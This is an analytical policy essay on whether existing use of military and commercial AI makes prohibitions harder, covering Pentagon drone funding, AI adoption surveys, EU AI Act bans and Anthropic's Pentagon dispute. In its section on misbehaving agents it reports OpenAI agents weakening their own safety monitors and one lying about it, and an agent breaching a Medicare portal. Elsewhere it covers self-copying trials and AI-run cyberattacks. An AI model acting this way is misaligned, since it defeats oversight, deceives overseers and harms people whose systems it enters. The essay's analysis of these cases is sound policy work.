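In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Novelly's *'A terrible risk'* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators were doubtful in June. The president's party then did badly in the November elections.

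Oliverio (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

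Only the 8 per cent for collaborative autonomy is explicitly for autonomy, though some of the unmanned systems will also have autonomous functions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, spoke in October of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later. A person can fly a one-way attack drone remotely, so his forecast is not a count of autonomous weapons.

These sums support the claim about timing in one respect. Lock-in grows as money is spent, and most of this money has only been requested. A limit on autonomous weapons would cost the United States less now than after it had built factories for millions of them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends more annual funding for drones and other priorities, and rejects reliance on one-time funding. Steady annual funding would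 give manufacturers a more lasting reason to lobby against a ban than a single large payment would.

However, Pentagon officials can oppose a slowdown in AI development without arguing that the military already relies on AI. According to Graham, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". His argument reflects the security dilemma, which would apply even if no American officer had ever used Maven.

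### What outsiders know about China

Public evidence about China's military AI comes mostly from what its army buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. It estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the same centre, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024.

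Contracts show what an army wants but not what its soldiers use, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret. There is no Chinese equivalent of Mazol's user counts. Xinhua's report on the Geneva deletions covers American and Russian conduct but not China's own military AI. Fear of what China might have can therefore shape American policy without anyone knowing how much China has fielded. A ban would need to reduce that uncertainty, but Coe and Vaynman argued that the inspections that could do so might reveal too much.

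### Firms that use AI and firms that use agents

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, and a quarter of establishments do, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Three other sources report surveys of workers instead: *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026, for Gallup), *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

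| What the survey counted in the United States | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments using AI in any business function | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| Employed adults using generative AI for work, May 2026 | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
| Employees using AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Employees using AI daily | 16% | Kemp |
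| Working hours spent using generative AI, May 2026 | 6.3% | Nordqvist |

The share of workers is higher than the share of establishments partly because large employers are more likely to use AI, and each counts as one establishment however many people work there. Some employees may also use chatbots without their firm's knowledge. In computing and publishing, more than 60 per cent of establishments use AI. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so its figures can't show a long trend.

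By these measures, nearly half of workers use generative AI for their jobs, but it takes up about a sixteenth of working time. Most firms could probably go back to working without it, though at some loss, so they do not appear to be locked in. Some industries rely on AI more, and the companies that develop it rely on it most.

None of these surveys counts agents. They count people as users whether they ask a chatbot for a summary or leave an agent running overnight with access to a company's servers. Red lines on self-copying or autonomous cyberattack concern only the second kind of use.

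There are few counts of agents. Pentagon staff had created 100,000 on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to Harper, but many of these may be unused. In September the Pentagon was still working out how to fit agents into its routines. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, based on a mid-2025 survey, found that 23 per cent of respondents' organisations were scaling up an agent system somewhere in the business and another 39 per cent were experimenting. No more than 10 per cent were scaling up agents in any single business function. These figures are probably too low by now, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, but they suggest that far fewer organisations rely on agents than use chatbots.

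AI agents' capabilities have grown much faster than their use as measured by the surveys. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder, mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR estimates that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

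A time horizon measures ability under test conditions. A firm may not trust an agent that fails half the time, and much work has no clear answer to check. But fast progress in agents could make the middle period in Collingridge's dilemma, when people know a technology's harms and can still do without it, very short, while the drafting alone in Geneva is due to take two years.

### Agents that misbehave

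The use of AI agents has already revealed some of their harms. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The best-known case did involve outsiders. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

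ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them for safety. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases are good evidence that deployed agents can break limits without any user asking them to, but poor evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI chose what to publish, and nobody can calculate a rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks its agents carried out. A company that investigates and discloses its failures will also look worse than one that does neither.

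The Australian reaction fits the theory that use can help a prohibition, because the government began to plan tougher rules after it suffered a breach. But minor effects on a data portal help campaigners much less than civilian injuries helped the campaign against landmines. As with the Patriot, better procedures may be a likelier result than a prohibition. Firms want agents that stay within their instructions, and products that do this more reliably would remove some of the pressure for a ban.

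### Red lines by stage of use

The table sorts seven candidate red lines by how far the practice each would forbid is already in use. "Partly in use" covers tests outside the laboratory, use by a few actors, and cases where AI does much of the work while people still make some of the main decisions.

| Candidate red line | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without human choice of target | Partly in use | Air defences have fired automatically at missiles for decades; Russia has tested self-targeting drones and reportedly uses them against Kyiv |
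| AI command of nuclear launch | Not known to be in use | No government admits to it, though secrecy could hide it |
| Mass surveillance | In regular use | Police in Xinjiang use software that pools personal data and flags people for investigation |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Partly in use | Agents have carried out most steps of real attacks after people chose the victims |
| Self-copying | Not known to be in use | Models have copied themselves in laboratory tests |
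| Help with biological weapons | Not known to be in use | Developers restrict models that they think could help, but there is no known attack |
| AI building its successors | Partly in use | AI writes much of the code at leading laboratories, with people still directing the work |

Only mass surveillance is clearly in regular use. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and described a system that gathers data on the region's residents and flags those it classes as suspicious (*China's Algorithms of Repression*, 2019). A ban would now require the Chinese authorities to dismantle a system they rely on, and other governments have milder versions they would want to keep.

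The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and left 80 to 90 per cent of the work to it. People chose the victims and approved a few important steps. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many of these attacks may count as autonomous if the word means that nobody directs each step, but not if it means that nobody chooses the victim.

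Definitions matter even more for AI that builds its successors. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). A red line against any help from AI would forbid how such companies work now, while one against development without people would forbid something DeepMind says it isn't doing. Engineers could still reach that point gradually, without any single decision to do so.

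AI models may be able to help make biological weapons well before anyone uses them to do so. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and found no significant difference between those with and without access in completing a core set of laboratory tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for risks from known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Of the seven lines, this one should meet the least resistance from people who profit from AI, because the 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, no legitimate business depends on making them, and a model that refuses to help can still do nearly all other work. Biologists will object, though, if models refuse harmless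 questions too.

Self-copying would also be easy to give up, because few customers would miss a function that let an agent spread on its own. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) instructed two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to make a working copy of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The trials show that the ability existed in 2024 on machines the researchers controlled, but not that any agent has spread on its own.

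States do not always find it easiest to agree on limits that nobody has yet breached, which suggests that early action is not what matters most. No state has given AI the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over it. But the UN resolution on the subject a year later met more opposition than the one on autonomous weapons. Military value and distrust seem to explain this better than use does, as they did for bombing from aircraft in 1907.

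### Where the comparison with weapons holds

The comparison is closest for uses that give one state an advantage over another. A government that fears a rival's cyberattacks or lead in AI development faces the same security dilemma as one that fears a rival's drones. It may support a limit in principle and still refuse to be the first to adopt it. Developers could also restore a forbidden function as quickly as armies could.

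Wide use is a weaker obstacle to prohibition where a red line forbids one behaviour of a product that stays on sale. Countries that gave up landmines had to destroy their stocks and find another way to defend their borders, but a company that stops its agents from copying themselves keeps its customers and nearly all of its revenue. In the formula for a government's gain from joining a ban, both the use forgone and the replacement cost would be close to zero. General adoption figures are therefore poor evidence that red lines are becoming unachievable, since a billion chatbot users do not create an interest in self-copying.

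Wide use makes a prohibition harder if the forbidden behaviour is what makes the product valuable. Customers pay for agents that work for hours without asking permission. A ban on acting without human approval would take away most of what they bought, and resistance to it should grow as more firms reorganise their work around agents. The same applies to AI that helps build its successors, at least among the companies competing to develop it.

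The most capable AI models can be controlled centrally, unlike drones, because a few companies run them on their own computers, where they can record what agents do and change the behaviour of every copy at once. These companies are in much the same position as the governments that kept their stocks of poison gas under central control. A model that anyone can download is more like a small drone, because once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't take them back or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

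But outsiders can see even less of an agent than of a drone. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had wreckage to examine. An agent that copies itself or weakens its own monitoring may leave only a log, often held by the company that would be in breach. Australia's government learned of the intrusion into its portal about three months late. A state that suspected a rival of letting AI design its successors would have even less evidence, because the work would take place inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

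## Case reports: limits on AI that was already in use

Governments and companies have tried to limit some kinds of AI that people were already using. The effect of existing use varied across five recent attempts, and it often mattered less than who had the power to set the limit and who would be worse off under it.

### Europe's prohibited practices

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids eight kinds of practice, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Some of these practices were already in use in Europe. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, before most of the Act's other rules. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

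| Forbidden practice | Use before the ban | What the Act still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminately collecting face images for a recognition database | The American firm Clearview AI built its database this way; Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 | Collecting images of particular people |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Police trials, for instance at a Berlin railway station in 2017 and 2018 | Searches for victims and for suspects in serious crimes, and prevention of imminent threats |
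| Reading people's emotions at work or in schools | Firms sold software for call centres and job interviews | Medical and safety uses |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Police forces had tried tools that score individuals | Tools that don't rely solely on profiling |

The exceptions are widest where public authorities wanted to use the technology. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live face recognition in public without exceptions for the police, but national governments insisted on exceptions and got them. The ban on indiscriminate collection of face images met less resistance. Data-protection authorities had already ruled against Clearview, so the new ban prohibited little that was still lawful.

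The effects of the bans are harder to identify. Some firms may have quietly withdrawn products, and others may have decided not to launch them, but neither leaves much of a public record. Hungary moved in the opposite direction. In March 2025, a month after the bans took effect, its parliament allowed the authorities to forbid Pride marches and the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Whether this broke the Act depends partly on whether the police compare faces live or from recordings, because the ban covers only live recognition.

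Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, turned ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images and posted them online. The EU was already amending the AI Act, chiefly to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. In response to the images, the Parliament and national governments both backed adding a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Negotiators reportedly kept the ban in the deal they reached in May. It is too early to judge its effects.

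Apps that "undress" people in photographs had been on sale for years, so wide use did not prevent this ban. Like landmine victims, the people harmed were easy to identify and sympathise with, and blocking such requests removes almost nothing of value from a general image generator. The same amending law relaxed rules that would have cost businesses much more than the ban.

### Which red lines have become law

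*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from outside the United States and China. The team searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and territories and the EU, none of which is home to a developer of the most capable models. By 30 July 2026 they had found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks.

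| What the prohibition targets | Number | Share in binding law | Share that name a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use, such as identifying people in a crowd | 90 | About half | About half |
| A capability, such as resisting shutdown | 24 | A fifth | Two-fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | – | – |

The collection contains roughly 45 binding prohibitions on uses and only about five on capabilities. Prohibitions are most common where they could be added to existing criminal law or online-safety rules. All but one of those in the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. In the whole collection, only one prohibition covers helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyberattacks.

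Rules against losing control of AI are more common, but most are in ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates. The rules also differ too much to combine easily. The Emirati documents forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and for a switch that stops a system immediately. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice sets out when developers must not proceed.

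The survey found binding law concentrated on practices that people already complain about, not on things nobody yet does, such as using AI to help make biological weapons or letting it copy itself. If wide use were the main obstacle to a prohibition, the things nobody yet does should be the easiest to ban. The finding fits Collingridge's argument that early control fails for lack of evidence of harm. It may also be that these governments can more easily bind a local police force or shop with a rule about use than a developer in California or Hangzhou with a rule about capability. Some governments may also think that the 1972 treaty on biological weapons already covers the worst case.

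The survey leaves out defence and national security, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds for military AI. Theory predicts that states will find it hardest to give something up in those fields.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent name no means of detecting a breach. Of those that do, only 14 per cent, or about eight prohibitions, identify a monitor other than the organisation that has to comply. Absolute bans are less likely than conditional ones to name a means of detection, and 27 of the 39 name none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to be in criminal codes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans usually belong to an existing system of supervision.

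The EU specifies how to detect violations of most of its AI prohibitions, but none of the nine dedicated AI regulators in the survey, including the EU's AI Office, has an explicit duty to monitor compliance with a prohibition.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, and governments have shown no sign of meeting the deadline. In a 2026 review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the law professor Simon Chesterman still counted the absence of red lines, especially on AI that people could not control or contain, as the main gap in global rules. The closest principle to an international red line is that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have opposed even that at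 the UN.

Participants in the campaign's workshops broadly agreed on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. Surveillance is not one of the six, although the campaign mentions it elsewhere as a possible red line. The six areas therefore leave out much of the existing binding law, including eight of the EU's provisions. Some of the six are fields with almost no binding law, so negotiators would have little national practice to copy.

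Experts at a workshop in February 2026 said that enforceable red lines would need agreed thresholds, a way to verify compliance, and a coalition of governments. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test the most capable models before release, but only with the developers' permission. The evaluators report that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do the tests.

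Existing use explains little of this failure. Most of the practices on the list are not known to be in regular use, and the missing thresholds would be a problem in any case. Chesterman attributes it instead to the need for a crisis before international institutions undergo major change, as when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He accepts that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible. But action on climate change remains difficult even though scientists largely agree about the problem, and he sees no such consensus about AI.

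If he is right, the campaign's deadline came too early, since no disaster had yet persuaded governments to act. The campaigners could answer that a crisis involving uncontrollable AI might leave no chance to write rules afterwards. But a serious scare may be enough to persuade governments. Chesterman notes signs in mid-2026 that worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic released a preview of its Claude Mythos model were starting to change governments' views.

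He also describes how use can weaken a red line even if no government comes to depend on the technology. In his view, many governments quietly tolerate Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Other states can later use a tolerated exception to justify their own actions. Some lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as illegal but legitimate, and Russia cited their arguments when it annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine. But soldiers still choose the targets for most Ukrainian drones, so other governments have had less to tolerate than Chesterman's wording suggests.

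### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

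The limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military therefore used Claude under the two limits for well over a year.

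In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law had not been written for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

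Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The judge in California later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

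The dispute was more about who decides how the military uses Claude than about anything the military was doing with it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose. Hegseth objected that a supplier should not hold "any veto power" over the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the military needed "full access" to models built into sensitive systems.

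Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, makes the best case for the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. An army does need to know that its software will work in an emergency, but the Pentagon had accepted these limits in writing, and Anthropic could not switch Claude off mid-mission.

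Dependence on Claude affected the dispute in other ways. American forces reportedly relied on it in Iran within hours of the ban, and the Pentagon allowed itself six months to remove it. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". So the more an army relies on a model in wartime, the less willing judges may be to intervene in support of a supplier's limits. Dependence also gave the Pentagon a reason to keep negotiating. Contract talks continued just after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.

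The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |

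Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges in Washington accepted the fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The California judge found no sign that officials had really believed this. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

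On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The judges had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would agree. Since 2018 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore the limits. The California court stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so the only question in the case is whether the government may punish a company for insisting on its terms.

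The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI made a deal with it on the day of the ban. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that, according to OpenAI's national security chief, the agreement kept the company's models in the cloud. She said this meant nobody could build them into an autonomous weapon, which has to run its software on board. That would rule out using the models inside a drone that picks its own target, but it would not stop a command program in a distant data centre from choosing targets and sending each drone to fixed coordinates.

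The contract wording that OpenAI published allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit refers to rules the government writes, whereas Anthropic had set its own. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it was signed. If that reading is wrong, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting its policy.

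Anthropic was able to limit the Pentagon's use of AI that was already in service as long as the Pentagon accepted the limits. They failed when the Pentagon wanted no such restrictions and could turn to competitors. A supplier's limit is weak for the same reason that a state hesitates to disarm alone, which is that rivals may not do the same.

### The Pentagon's own directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and took its current form in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, although the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive is the main American limit on autonomous weapons, but it has never banned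 them.

In June 2026 Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered a new version of the directive, which the Pentagon does not seem to have published yet. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which requirements the new version loosens.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. If the directive adopted Bondar and Mande's wider definition, which covers command software, it would apply to more systems but might require fewer reviews of each.

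The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo issued two months after Hegseth proposed the command. It would have its own staff and budget, and its commanders would have strong reason to resist a later ban.

But the order to revise the directive came about four months before Hegseth proposed the command, and most of the money for autonomous weapons was then still only a request to Congress. Plans to use these weapons therefore seem to have put pressure on the limit before they were used much, as happened with bombing from the air. If wide use were what closes the chance to prohibit, we would expect the use to have come before the pressure.

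Support for voluntary limits on military AI has also fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States did not. Military use of AI grew between the two meetings, but the American government also changed. China's decisions about signing don't closely follow its use of AI either, since it endorsed the first such declaration in 2023 but did not sign in 2024.

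### Limits on models nobody has built

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed ways to hold back future models. These proposals come closest to a pre-emptive ban because they concern abilities that no model has yet.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. To measure ability, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

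(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Developers can estimate perplexity fairly well from the planned size of a training run, so a limit could apply before a model exists. Such a limit also doesn't require a list of every dangerous thing a model might do, so it is one answer to the lack of thresholds in national law.

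Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he doubted the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

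In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and it has paused the general release of such models until its filters against misuse improve. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An effect this small is plausible if smaller experiments continue and competitors don't wait.

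Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas the pause in releases is a response to a weakness in existing safeguards. Testing can also reveal harm before release. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute recorded agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times in ten test runs. Such evidence could ease Collingridge's dilemma, because it lets a developer learn about some harms while a model is still easy to withhold.

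Existing use did not prevent these proposals, partly because they leave the companies' current products on sale. For the same reason, they are a weak test of whether AI already in use can be limited. A limit will hurt a company's business when it forbids the company to train or release a valuable model and a competitor has one nearly ready. Neither proposal yet binds anyone outside the company that made it.

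### What five unlike cases can support

The five cases can disprove sweeping claims. The EU banned practices that companies were already selling, so wide use does not always prevent a prohibition. Governments have made limited progress on the Global Call, which shows that agreement can be hard even when a technology is not in use.

These cases can't show how often use blocks a limit. Five prominent cases are not a representative sample, and three of them (the lawsuit, the directive and the companies' proposals) are unfinished. The cases also leave out limits that nobody proposed because the technology was already too entrenched, just as bans on machine guns were missing from the historical record. And they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of use. The EU was writing law for its own market, Anthropic was negotiating a contract, and the Global Call needed the consent of rival powers.

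These three cases suggest that resistance to a limit depends more on the interests of those who would have to obey it than on the number of users. The EU's ban on live face recognition has its widest exceptions where governments wanted the tool. The ban on sexual images gained support where almost nobody with influence stood to lose. The Pentagon objected to limits on uses it said it had no plans for, because it wanted to keep the option.

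None of the five cases involves a government giving up a military AI function that its forces relied on. Such a case would be the most informative for autonomous weapons. The EU exempts military systems from its AI Act, and after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon changed suppliers but kept using AI for targeting.
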